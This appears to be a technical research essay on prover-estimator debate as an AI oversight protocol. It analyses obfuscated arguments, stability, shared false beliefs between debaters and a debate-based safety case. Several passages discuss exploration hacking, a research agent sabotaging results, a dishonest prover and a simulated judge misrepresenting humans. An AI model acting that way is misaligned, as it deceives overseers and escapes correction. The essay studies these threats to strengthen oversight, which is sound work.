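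Bob loses whatever Alice receives. Until the human answers, the rewards test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gives the claim a 20% chance but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, Alice is rewarded for having reported that 20% was too low. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and are largest for the human check at the end.

### A hundred intervals and one factor

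In this example, *q* = 10, *d* = 2 and ρ = 4, and *N* is the product of two different primes, so exactly one prime factor lies below the square root of *N*. Alice says that *N* is prime. She divides the range below the square root into ten intervals, then divides one of those into ten again. We assume that a human with a computer can search any one of the hundred small intervals this could produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch this kind of argument for general *q*. The figures here follow from their paper's reward rules but do not appear in it.

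Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice gets nothing at the start. He knows that exactly one of the ten intervals contains the factor and has no reason to suspect one more than another, so he gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one interval fails. Every draw from these combinations makes the main claim false, which matches his opening estimate, so Alice gains nothing when the two are compared. Bob's estimates give each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. When Alice splits an interval into ten parts, Bob divides the other 10% equally among them, so each part has a 1% chance of containing the factor.

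In the final round, Alice can report that Bob's 99% is too low. If she cannot locate the factor, she is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but she loses 0.99 the one time she is wrong. Her average gain is zero, and reporting "too high" does no better. If she had answered "composite" at the start, Bob's estimate would have given her a score of 1/64, or about 0.016, so she scores less with the obfuscated argument than with the truth.

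This outcome depends on Bob having the right amount of doubt. If he trusted all ten intervals, his figures would imply that *N* is prime, and Alice could collect 1/16 by reporting that his opening estimate of 0 was too low. If he doubted everything heavily and gave the last interval even odds, she would make 0.49 on average from the human check alone.

Bob must also account for the dependence between intervals. If he treated the ten intervals as independent and gave each a 90% chance of being free of factors, the chance that all ten were free of factors would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Alice would then gain about 0.022 from the mismatch with his opening estimate, which is more than she gets for telling the truth. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in their debates. An honest debater may know that two claims cannot both be true but not which one is false, and separate probabilities of 50% cannot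 express that. They solved this by making each answer conditional on the earlier ones.

Bob's ignorance is harmless here because Alice shares it. If she could factor *N* and he could not, she could steer the debate to the interval that contains the factor, report that his 99% is too high, and collect a reward of 0.99. This would expose the flaw in her own argument, but she would gain far more than the 1/64 she gave up by lying about the main claim. The soundness theorem excludes this case by giving Bob access to any skill Alice has.

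### The two halves of the guarantee

Let *x* be a question drawn from a distribution μ, and *L*(*x*) its correct answer. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to Alice, and *V*^(*A*,*B*)(*x*) her total reward when she plays *A* and Bob plays *B*. The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Theorem 6.1, has two parts.

- Completeness: suppose some strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the question and every subquestion in its decomposition, except on a fraction γ of questions, where γ is below ½. Suppose also that its decomposition is ρ-stable except on a fraction γ. Then Alice has a strategy *A* such that, against every *B* of any computational power, E[*V*^(*A*,*B*)(*x*)] ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. The expectation is over the random draws in the debate.
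- Soundness: for every *A* in 𝒜 there is a *B*, not much larger than *A*, such that the average of *V*^(*A*,*B*)(*x*) over questions from μ is at most Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. The slack η can be any positive number, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob.

Completeness holds because the stakes grow at least as fast as Bob can shrink his errors. Suppose that Alice's claim is true and Bob's opening estimate is too low by ε. This gains him ε/ρ^(*d*+1) in the opening draw. An honest Alice reports "too low" and always pursues the subclaim on which Bob is furthest from the truth. Bob can contradict his opening estimate at once, or he can keep his figures consistent by misjudging the subclaims too. Because the argument is stable, the largest of those errors must be at least ε/ρ, and the stakes have grown by a factor of ρ. When he returns to the truth, or the human supplies it, he has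 lost ε/ρ^*d* in total, which is ρ times what he gained.

Soundness limits the reward a dishonest Alice can earn. If she is wrong about every main claim, her average reward is at most η. If she is wrong about a fifth of them, it is at most η plus four-fifths of the honest reward. This half of the theorem does not require the argument to be stable, and it holds even when neither debater can answer the subclaims, provided that Bob plays the strategy that the theorem guarantees exists.

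In prover-estimator debate, each Alice may need a different Bob, whereas in doubly-efficient debate one honest Bob works against every Alice. The prover-estimator guarantee concerns Bob's average result over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats both features as limitations and calls the dependence of Bob's winning strategy on Alice's "potentially complicated".

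### Wrong in no way that Alice can detect

When Bob gives a 99% chance to the false claim about the interval that contains the factor, he is off by 99 percentage points. This doesn't hurt him on average, because Alice cannot tell that interval from the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this idea precise by adapting outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and co-authors introduced in 2021.

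Let *g*(*x*) be the correct answers to the subclaims that arise in a situation *x*, and *h*(*x*) the distribution that Bob states. A test *f* takes the situation, a set of answers *z* and Bob's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is (δ, ℱ)-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test *f* in a set ℱ,

|E[*f*(*x*, *g*(*x*), *h*(*x*))] − E[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))]| < δ,

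where *z* is a draw from *h*(*x*) and both averages run over the situations that arise in the debate. If someone secretly replaced the true answers with a draw from Bob's distribution, no test in ℱ would shift its average result by δ or more.

One such test might check whether the third interval is free of factors. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten intervals, the true answer is yes for 90% of numbers, and Bob's draw is also yes 90% of the time. A test that could factor *N* would better distinguish the two, because the true answers always place the failure in the interval that contains the factor, while Bob's draws do so one time in ten.

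The set ℱ contains the tests that a small circuit can run while consulting Alice's strategy. Such a circuit can compute both her choice of subclaim and her report on Bob's error, so her reward in each round is the result of one of these tests. If the judge used the true answers in step 4, the reward would measure the error in Bob's previous estimate, and Alice could gain at most δ from it on average. Using a draw from Bob's new distribution instead changes the average by at most another δ. She therefore averages less than 2δ per round, and her total apart from the opening reward is small.

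If Alice could factor *N*, a test in ℱ could too. Bob's even spread of doubt would then fail, and he would have to consult her strategy to find the factor himself. Similarity between the debaters helps here. If they are two copies of one model and Bob cannot factor *N*, Alice naturally cannot either, so she cannot exploit his inability.

The definition includes averaging over questions. For any one *N*, some test happens to give the right interval, and Alice might do the same. We can tell whether she has a method only from her record over many numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was necessary but had not proved it.

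### What the estimator costs

The soundness proof constructs a suitable Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating all 2^*q* combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test can distinguish his draws from the truth by δ or more, the procedure shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. A standard result on this method, online gradient descent, shows that the corrections stop after on the order of 2^*q*/δ² steps.

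Nobody could carry out this procedure on hard questions, because each correction requires the true answers. But the Bob at the end of it can be small, since he only has to apply the list of corrections while consulting Alice's strategy. His circuit has a size on the order of

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may query Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because Bob represents a probability for every combination of answers, corrects all of them on the order of 2^*q* times, and then outputs the whole distribution.

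Because the exponential factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, *q* must stay small. If Alice split the drug review into all forty studies at once, the factor would be 2¹²⁰, or roughly 10³⁶. To avoid this, she would have to divide the studies into small groups over several levels, and each extra level makes the honest reward ρ times smaller.

The slack η has to be small compared with that reward, or the theorem would allow a liar to earn as much as an honest prover. In the prime-number example, the honest reward is 1/64. If η is a tenth of that, the factor 1/η² alone is about 400,000, while checking all hundred intervals would take a hundred searches. The theorem concerns how computation grows in much deeper debates, where checking every final subclaim takes on the order of *q*^*d* steps. Bob's size grows with ρ^(2*d*) because η must shrink with the reward, so with the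 published bound a deep debate saves work only if ρ² is below *q*.

The theorem proves that the right Bob exists, but not that training will find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models of one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators. They saw no reliable improvement in the estimator's probabilities, though they did not test obfuscated arguments.

### True arguments that the protocol turns away

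A protocol that rejected every long argument would also be sound, so the value of prover-estimator debate depends on which true claims Alice can still win. Suppose instead that *N* is prime, and Alice argues for this with the same hundred intervals. Every subclaim is true, and she knows it from the fast test. An honest Bob would agree with her and lose 1/64. But he can also deny that *N* is prime and spread his doubt exactly as he did for the composite number. His figures are consistent from round to round, so he loses nothing until the human confirms that the last interval contains no factor. Alice then collects 1/100 from him, which is less than he would have lost by agreeing with her.

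Completeness does not apply because the argument is too fragile. If any one of the ten subclaims were false, the conclusion would be overturned, so giving each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being false is enough to deny the conclusion with certainty. That gives a stability of ρ = 10, and the debate allows only 4. Operators could set ρ to 10, but the honest reward would fall to 1/1000. Getting a useful training signal would then take on the order of a hundred debates, about as many as if Bob picked intervals at random.

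This is the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano described. Bob's doubts are identical whether *N* is prime or composite, except that when *N* is composite, the human finds a factor in one final interval in a hundred. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable, so it rejects both. The loss is smaller if Alice has another way to make the same case, since a single stable argument is enough. A programmer who cannot prove every line of a program correct might instead supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if several are uninformative. Mathematical proofs usually lack this redundancy. For these, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs and leaving the fuzzier claims to debate.

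Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the revised prover-estimator paper, have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses if its ρ exceeds the limit. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to judge whether any subclaim is true.

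In the drug review, Alice says that all forty studies are sound, and the evidence is sufficient if at least thirty are. If the evidence is insufficient, at least eleven of her answers are wrong, so Bob can pick a study at random and find an error at least 27.5% of the time. This corresponds to a ρ of 40/11, or about 3.6. If exactly thirty studies were sound and Alice correctly said so, a single mistake would be enough to change the verdict. Her ρ would then be 30, and she would lose with a true claim if the limit on ρ were any lower.

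In a debate with *d* levels, Bob has a single honest strategy that makes a false claim lose with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever strategy Alice uses. This bound holds for each individual question, so repeating the debate on the order of ρ^*d* log *n* times makes detection nearly certain.

Li and colleagues also prove that fragile arguments take many oracle queries to verify under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. If an argument's ρ is at least some value at every step, Bob and the judge together need on the order of that value to the power *d* queries. For the hundred intervals, that is about a hundred queries, so no black-box method can do much better than checking them all. The Miller–Rabin test does better because it uses facts about multiplication that a black box would hide. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could open up human judgement in the same way.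 They leave open whether a protocol could get past the limit by using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

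## Prover-estimator debate when both debaters believe the same falsehood

In the prime-number debate, Bob cannot find the factor, but he knows that one exists, so he spreads his doubt over the intervals, which keeps Alice from profiting. If Bob instead shares Alice's false belief and confidently accepts whatever she accepts, he has no reason to lower any of his probabilities, and Alice receives as much reward as if she were right.

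### What a mistaken prover earns

Suppose a health agency trains two debaters on drug reviews, with ρ = 2 and *d* = 5. In a fraction σ of the reviews, Alice wrongly says the evidence suffices, because she counts studies that left out the patients who dropped out. Bob accepts those studies too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not work through this case, so the calculations below are ours, based on their reward rules.

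In one of the reviews that Alice gets wrong, Bob gives her verdict a probability of 1, so the judge's draw agrees with her and she receives the full opening reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), or 1/64. She reports that his estimate is about right, which counts as 0. At each of the five splits, Bob is certain of the same answers as Alice, and those answers imply the claim above them. In the last round, a human reads one of the flawed studies and calls it unsound. Alice's reward for that round is her report times the difference between the human's answer and Bob's estimate, or 0 × (0 − 1) = 0. Neither debater gains or loses anything from the human's correct answer, so the reward gives them no reason to change.

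Alice's total is 1/64, the same as an honest prover earns for a correct verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, because it will fall below a known threshold if she cannot support her answers with stable arguments that she knows to be correct. This check fails when Bob shares her mistakes, because the average is then 1/64 whether σ is 0 or ½. It works only if training has already made Bob a good opponent for this particular Alice.

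The honest prover in the completeness proof never reports "about right". She reports "too low" on every claim she believes and "too high" on every claim she rejects. If Alice followed that rule, she would lose a full point, 64 times the opening reward, whenever the human rejected a study that both debaters trusted. Training would respond to such a loss, but Alice could avoid it by reporting "about right" or by steering the debate to a different study, and her verdict would still be wrong.

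### A better estimator exists

Theorem 6.1 guarantees that for every Alice there is some Bob who holds her average payoff to (1 − σ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Against the Bob who shares her belief, she averages 1/ρ^(*d*+1). A better Bob could therefore cut her payoff by at least

σ/ρ^(*d*+1) − η.

The theorem still holds because it guarantees only that this Bob exists, and Alice is facing a different one. The mistaken pair is not an equilibrium if that expression exceeds α, the largest gain from switching that we allow at an equilibrium.

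With σ = 0.05, the gain before subtracting η is 0.05/64, or about 0.0008 per debate. The slack η must be smaller than that, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². If η is half the gain, the 1/η² factor alone is about 6.6 million. Rarer shared errors require a larger Bob, because this factor quadruples each time σ halves.

The better Bob can lower Alice's reward without knowing which of her verdicts are wrong. If Alice errs in 5% of reviews that look alike, he can give each of her verdicts on them a probability of 95%. The opening draw then agrees with her 95% of the time, which lowers her average opening reward to 0.95/64. He must also assign matching uncertainty to the subclaims, so that his estimates are consistent across levels, and his final estimates must match how often people accept the studies that the debates reach.

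The corrections that produce this Bob in the proof require the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run". When the debaters share a false belief, an early correction would compare how often Alice's verdicts are right (95%) with how often Bob says they are (100%). Working out the 95% figure would require knowing how often Alice is wrong, which is what the debate was meant to find out.

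Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Jacob Pfau asked Beth Barnes whether she doubted the result because the proof shows only that small circuits for Bob exist, a guarantee that might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that her concern had always been completeness. Pfau's question still applies here, because a shared false belief is a failure of soundness in training.

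Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) support the worry in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, which treats debate as a learning problem and shows that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides, and they see a verdict after each debate but never learn the correct answer. For some problems, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn at all, while two who cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. These are specially constructed problems with a yes-or-no judge, so they don't show that training would fail to find the better Bob, only that his existence doesn't guarantee it would succeed.

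### Doubting the verdict alone does not pay

Suppose training adjusts one of Bob's estimates at a time, and first lowers his opening estimate from 100% to 95% without changing his estimates for the subclaims. This gains him 0.05/64 from the opening draw. But his subclaim estimates still imply 100%, so Alice can report "too low" and collect 0.05/32. On balance Bob loses 0.05/64, the same amount the full correction would have earned him before subtracting η.

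| Situation (ρ = 2, *d* = 5) | Alice's average payoff per debate |
|---|---|
| Alice is always right and Bob agrees | 0.0156 |
| Alice is wrong in 5% of reviews and Bob agrees | 0.0156 |
| Alice is wrong in 5% of reviews, Bob doubts only her verdicts by 5 points, and she reports "too low" | 0.0164 |
| Alice is wrong in 5% of reviews and Bob's doubt is accurate on average at every level | 0.0148 |

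For a general ρ, Bob's reward falls by ε(ρ − 1)/ρ^(*d*+1) if he doubts only the verdict by ε. In the completeness proof, this is the penalty for doubting a true claim. Because every reward before the human's answer depends only on consistency, Bob receives the same penalty when he begins to doubt a false claim.

Extending his doubt by a level or two does not help Bob. Suppose the argument is ρ-stable around the answers that both debaters believe. Five points of doubt about the verdict then require at least 2.5 points about some subclaim, at least 1.25 points at the level below that, and so on. The stakes double at each level, so wherever Bob's doubt stops, Alice can gain at least 0.05/32 if she has followed it down to that level. Bob has to make six estimates consistent along the path from the verdict to the individual study before the human's answer can show that he was right.

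A language model produces all six of Bob's estimates from the same weights, so a training update that makes him warier of one kind of study might lower them together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns against something close to his best response. The extra updates give Bob more chances to find the change that lowers all six estimates, though lowering only some of them still reduces his reward.

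Even the gain from the coordinated change is hard to detect. Suppose Bob gives each final study a 95% chance of being sound, people reject 5% of those studies, and Alice always reports "too low". She gains 0.05 in 95% of debates and loses 0.95 in the other 5%. Her average in that round is zero, but the standard deviation is about 0.22, which is about 280 times Bob's expected gain of 0.0008. For that gain to reach twice its standard error, training would need about 310,000 debates, each with a human answer. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the random draws in the earlier rounds.

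Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^*d* debates to appear, which would be 32 here. Their estimate assumes that Alice lies often. When she is wrong only 5% of the time, the difference in payoff is a twentieth as large, and the number of debates needed to measure a difference grows with the inverse square of its size.

### Betting against a belief one holds

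Alice has a much quicker way to expose the shared error, although she has no reason of her own to try it. When Bob is certain that a study is sound, reporting "too high" never scores less than reporting "about right". "Too high" scores 1 if the human rejects the study and 0 if the human accepts it, while "about right" scores 0 in both cases. If people reject 5% of the studies that the debates reach, Alice would gain an extra 0.05 per debate by always reporting "too high" in the last round, which is 64 times the gain available to Bob.

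Bob would then learn to lower his estimates for individual studies. That would leave his estimate for the claim one level up too high, which Alice could also exploit. In this way, the human's answers could lead Bob to lower his estimates level by level, from the studies up to the verdict, even though he would not benefit from working downward from the verdict.

But Alice would have to make reports that contradict her beliefs. Suppose she does so in one debate in a thousand, and one in twenty of those ends at a study that people reject. The telltale reward of 1 then appears once in 20,000 debates. It appears even less often if she usually steers towards studies that people accept. She can also collect it without changing her verdict, by continuing to say that the evidence suffices, taking the opening reward, and betting against Bob in the last round.

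Developers could also use the human's answers as labels for Bob's final estimates, whatever Alice reports. This would audit claims that nobody disputes, which the protocol's rewards do not do. About 1,900 answers would be enough to estimate a 5% rejection rate to within a percentage point.

The newer protocol of Li and colleagues does not require either debater to act against a belief. Bob picks subclaims at random, so he can expose an error that he believes. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, a false verdict loses at least once in 32 debates. If 5% of verdicts are false, at least one debate in 640 ends with a human contradicting both debaters. A correct and sufficiently stable argument never loses, so each such loss is unambiguous evidence of a mistake. A person must judge the final subclaim, because random selection does not expose the error if a model that shares the false belief judges it instead.

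Experiments on training debaters are at an early stage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, found that the main benefit of debate emerged during training, because debate kept the judge robust. It addresses a weakness in the judge, whereas here the judge would answer correctly if a debate gave the answer any weight.

### What holds at equilibrium

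Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues models the end point of training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice commits first because the soundness proof can construct Bob's strategy only after hers is fixed. In an α-approximate equilibrium, Bob could gain at most α by responding differently, and Alice could gain at most α by committing to another strategy, given how Bob would respond to it.

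The theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(*d*+1) and requires α to be smaller than that. It has two further conditions:

- One prover in the class 𝒜 correctly answers the question and every subquestion, except on a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this 𝒜-provability.
- The decomposition is ρ-stable, except on a fraction of the same size.

Then in every α-approximate equilibrium with Alice leading,

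Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] > 1 − 5ε.

The proof compares Alice's equilibrium payoff with her payoff from playing honestly. Suppose she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions. Bob has a strategy that limits her payoff to (1 − γ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, so in equilibrium she earns at most α more than that. If she committed to the honest strategy instead, she would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(*d*+1), even against Bob's best response. The honest payoff can exceed her equilibrium payoff by at most α. Combining these bounds gives γ ≤ 2ε + (η + 2α)ρ^(*d*+1), which is less than 5ε.

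The exceptions must be so rare because an honest Alice earns 1/64 on a question she can handle but might lose a full point in the last round on one she cannot. A few questions she cannot handle could eliminate her advantage over a dishonest prover.

For the mistaken pair, Bob's half of the equilibrium condition gives a tighter limit. Alice collects the full reward on every question, so the pair can be an equilibrium only if σ/ρ^(*d*+1) is at most η + α, which means σ is below 2ε. With ε = 0.01, Bob cannot keep confidently accepting wrong verdicts in 5% of reviews. This limit depends only on soundness, so it holds even if every prover in 𝒜 makes the same mistake. However, it applies to Bob's confidence, and whether the wrong verdicts themselves disappear depends on which other provers are available.

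### If some prover in the class knows better

Suppose 𝒜 contains a prover who knows that a study must count the patients who quit. In a review that Alice gets wrong, this prover says that the evidence is insufficient. Bob is certain that it is sufficient, so this prover gives up the opening reward. She then reports "too high" at every level, follows the flawed subclaims down to a flawed study, and receives a reward of 1 when the human rejects it. Alice earns 1/64 for the same review. If such reviews make up 5% of all reviews, the better prover earns about 0.05 more per debate, even before Bob adapts.

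Since the incentive is large, the difficulty is finding her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the strategy sets could contain all language models of a given architecture and size. A class that broad almost certainly includes a model that has the right rule about missing patients, so this error need not stop provability from holding. But every model that training reaches might share the error. If 𝒜 contains only the models that training can reach, the theorem describes training more closely, but its premise becomes much harder to check.

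A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were the same or similar models, and that any such result needs a "B knows what A knows" condition. Under that condition, Alice cannot hide a flaw she has found from Bob. Two copies of one model may well satisfy it, but then Bob is also likely to lack whatever knowledge Alice lacks. Even if 𝒜 contains a better prover, that prover does not help either debater until training produces it.

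### If no prover in the class knows better

When every prover in 𝒜 has the blind spot, provability fails. With ε = 0.01, Theorem 6.2 allows exceptions on about one question in 6,400. An error on 5% of questions is 320 times that rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee about Alice's accuracy.

Soundness still guarantees that there is a Bob who discounts Alice's verdicts at the right average rate. He gives a probability of 95% in every one of the reviews that look alike to both debaters, and Alice's average payoff falls to about 0.95/64. The payoff check then partly works, because developers who measured that average precisely enough would see that it was 5% below the honest level, but they still wouldn't know which verdicts were wrong. Alice would gain nothing by changing her answers, since "yes" is right in 95% of these reviews and no available prover can identify the other 5%.

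How many studies Bob must doubt depends on what Alice can notice. In the drug review, both debaters see that patients are missing and think it acceptable. Bob could consult Alice about missing patients and doubt only the studies that have them. In the soundness proof, Bob has to pass tests that can consult Alice's strategy. If her responses distinguish the flawed studies from the sound ones, his estimates must reflect the difference. He could then reject every flawed study, and a slightly more complex prover could do the same. If the twelve studies instead contained invented data that neither model could distinguish from real data, Bob could only lower his estimates for all similar studies equally.

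That equal discount also depends on the questions used in training. If Alice's error rate is 5% on the training reviews but 20% in a new field of medicine, Bob's 95% estimate is too high there. The soundness guarantee is an average over the distribution μ, so it doesn't cover a different mix of questions.

### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm where it is used. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. The sketch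 defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake fails that standard just as a lie does.

The argument has four main claims. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training stops that fraction from growing during deployment. Finally, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

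A pair with a shared false belief could easily appear to have reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues would support a claim of local convergence by observing that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable, and both would be true of the mistaken pair. The developer must then argue that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against the possibility that training gets stuck in a local minimum.

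They guess that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from strategies they have not tried. Taken literally, such a guarantee would also cover innocent mistakes, because a debater that has never thought of a better strategy forgoes the same reward as one that deliberately avoids it. But the guarantee would have to be very precise, because Bob's missed gain of 0.0008 is only 5% of an honest prover's small reward.

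Several proposed methods could miss a shared error. One is to draw many samples from a trusted model and see whether the best of them earns more. If that model shares the false belief and departs from it once in 10,000 samples, 100 samples would reveal the better strategy about 1% of the time. Another is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob, treating a stable reward for Alice as evidence that she was not hiding anything, but her reward will also stay stable if Bob's training never finds the better estimator. A third is to put the model in circumstances where it would answer differently. This could expose deliberate avoidance, but a model that sincerely believes the falsehood may give the same answer everywhere. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust exploration guarantees a "major gap".

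The sketch also replaces the human judge with a simulated one, which could remove the only source of correction. Buhl and colleagues worry most that the model simulating the judge will deliberately misrepresent human judgement. A simulated judge that shares the debaters' false belief would do the same damage unintentionally. It would accept the flawed studies, so a report of "too high" would never be rewarded, and no amount of exploration by Alice or Bob would reveal the error. The safety case would then depend on comparing the simulation with real people on the questions where the models agree.

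Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training, and leave open how much systematic error is acceptable. Lechner and colleagues give a reason to set the limit low. For every constant *m* greater than 1, they construct a problem that a learner can solve with only *m* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *m* times *k*. The error rate in learning by debate may therefore stay several times higher than the judge's, whereas in standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels, it can approach the rate of bad labels. This is a worst-case result, but it undermines any assumption that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time produces a debater who is wrong about 1% of the time.

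Continued training is meant to deal with changes in behaviour after deployment. Developers use debate to evaluate every answer and regularly update the model with the same reward as before. If that reward did not penalise the shared belief during the original training, more training will not make it do so. New kinds of questions might expose the belief, but only if one debater no longer shares it and the belief is debated before an accurate judge. The agent's final paper must also pass several debates with a specially trained checker. If the checker missed a false claim half the time, independently in each debate, ten debates would all miss it in about one paper in a thousand. But if both sides of each debate believe the claim, all ten will probably pass it.

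For errors that no debater explores, Buhl and colleagues rely instead on the low-stakes condition. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as a capable adversary could make it do, then argue that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. This argument doesn't require anyone to find the errors, and its assumption about harm is probably too pessimistic for sincere mistakes. But it still needs an upper limit on the number of errors, and the payoff check would give the same healthy average for σ = 0.05 as for σ = 0.

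How the errors cluster also matters. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run has about ten bad actions and almost certainly won't reach 50. If the errors instead all fall in one run in a hundred, because that run lies entirely within a shared blind spot, the average is still ten per run, but that run contains 1,000 bad actions. Resetting the datacentre prevents plans from carrying over from one run to the next, but every new copy of the model starts with the same false belief.

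## Supporting evidence that fails all at once

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if the argument for it is fragile, so Alice has good reason to offer more evidence than the claim needs. The extra tests in the programming example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide this safety margin. If the tests have unrelated weaknesses, they will almost never all mislead at once. But if Alice wrote every test from the same misreading of the specification, the program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

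The drug review also has a margin, since the debaters believe that forty studies are sound and the agency needs only thirty. In their 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared the stability of an argument to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and check whether the conclusion changes. The drug review would pass that check, because dropping any one study leaves thirty-nine. But dropping the twelve that ignored the missing patients leaves twenty-eight, which is too few to support the conclusion.

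### How much error an argument can absorb

The July 2026 version defines stability as follows. Let *z* be the correct answers to the *q* subclaims, and *M*_D the rule that combines them into a conclusion. Bob states a joint distribution over possible answers, and the judge draws *z′* from it. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every distribution that Bob could state,

Pr[*M*_D(*z′*) ≠ *M*_D(*z*)] ≤ ρε whenever Pr[*z′*ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ] ≤ ε for each subclaim *i*.

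The probabilities on the right are marginal: each is the probability of one subclaim, regardless of the others. The definition limits how much Bob may doubt each subclaim but not how his doubts coincide, so ρ has to cover the most damaging combination.

One way to find ρ is to calculate how often Bob can overturn the conclusion if he can make each subclaim fail with probability up to ε and choose which ones fail together. If all *q* subclaims must hold, as in the prime-number argument, Bob does best by never letting two fail together. He then overturns the conclusion with probability *q*ε, so ρ = *q*. If the rule is a majority vote and all the subclaims are true, he must make at least (*q* + 1)/2 of them fail together (for odd *q*). The expected number of failures is at most *q*ε, so this happens with probability at most 2*q*ε/(*q* + 1), and ρ is always below 2.

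Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which only two thirds of the subclaims are true. Bob needs to flip only a sixth of all the subclaims to tie the vote, which we count as a failure. He has a budget of ε for each true subclaim, so ρ is two thirds divided by one sixth, or 4.

| Rule and correct answers | ρ | Largest chance that 1% errors overturn the conclusion | Honest reward after five levels, 1/ρ⁶ |
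|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subclaims must hold, and all are true | 10 | 10% | 1/1,000,000 |
| Majority of 101, all true | 1.98 | 1.98% | about 1/60 |
| Majority, two thirds true | 4 | 4% | 1/4,096 |

Mathematicians who study yes-or-no functions already call this number fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if flipping all of its answers changes the conclusion. Give each block a weight of zero or more, so that the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity of the rule at *z* is the largest possible total weight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when this quantity is at most ρ. A block's weight multiplied by ε is the probability Bob assigns to that block failing together.

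The same number also measures how easy it is to find an error by sampling. Linear programming duality guarantees that a total weight of ρ can be divided among the subclaims so that every sensitive block gets at least 1. Picking a subclaim at random in proportion to these weights then gives at least a 1/ρ chance of landing in whichever block is wrong. In a majority vote of 101, a uniform choice finds one of 51 wrong votes about half the time. This matches the detection rate per level in the newer protocol of Li and colleagues.

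For any rule that depends on its subclaims, ρ is at least 1, because Bob can put all his doubt into a single event in which a whole sensitive block fails. So in the worst case, extra evidence can't make a conclusion more reliable than the individual pieces. The rule "true if at least one piece of evidence holds" reaches ρ = 1 when every piece is true, but ρ rises to *q* when every piece is false, because a single mistaken yes then changes the answer.

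Large votes also raise the published bound on Bob's size, which grows with 2^(3*q*). Alice could keep *q* at three by arranging 243 pieces of evidence in groups of three over five levels, with a majority vote in each group, but fewer errors can then overturn the result. Overturning a single vote of 243 takes 122 wrong pieces, while overturning the nested version takes only 32 well-placed ones, because two out of three are enough at every level. Each level has a ρ of 1.5, so the five levels together multiply the error rate by up to 7.6. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether anyone can remove one of the factors in the estimator's size, which include stability and the branching factor.

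### The error in the 2025 definition

The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities. Bob states the probability that each subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones, and the definition considered only distributions in which each of these probabilities was within ε of the truth.

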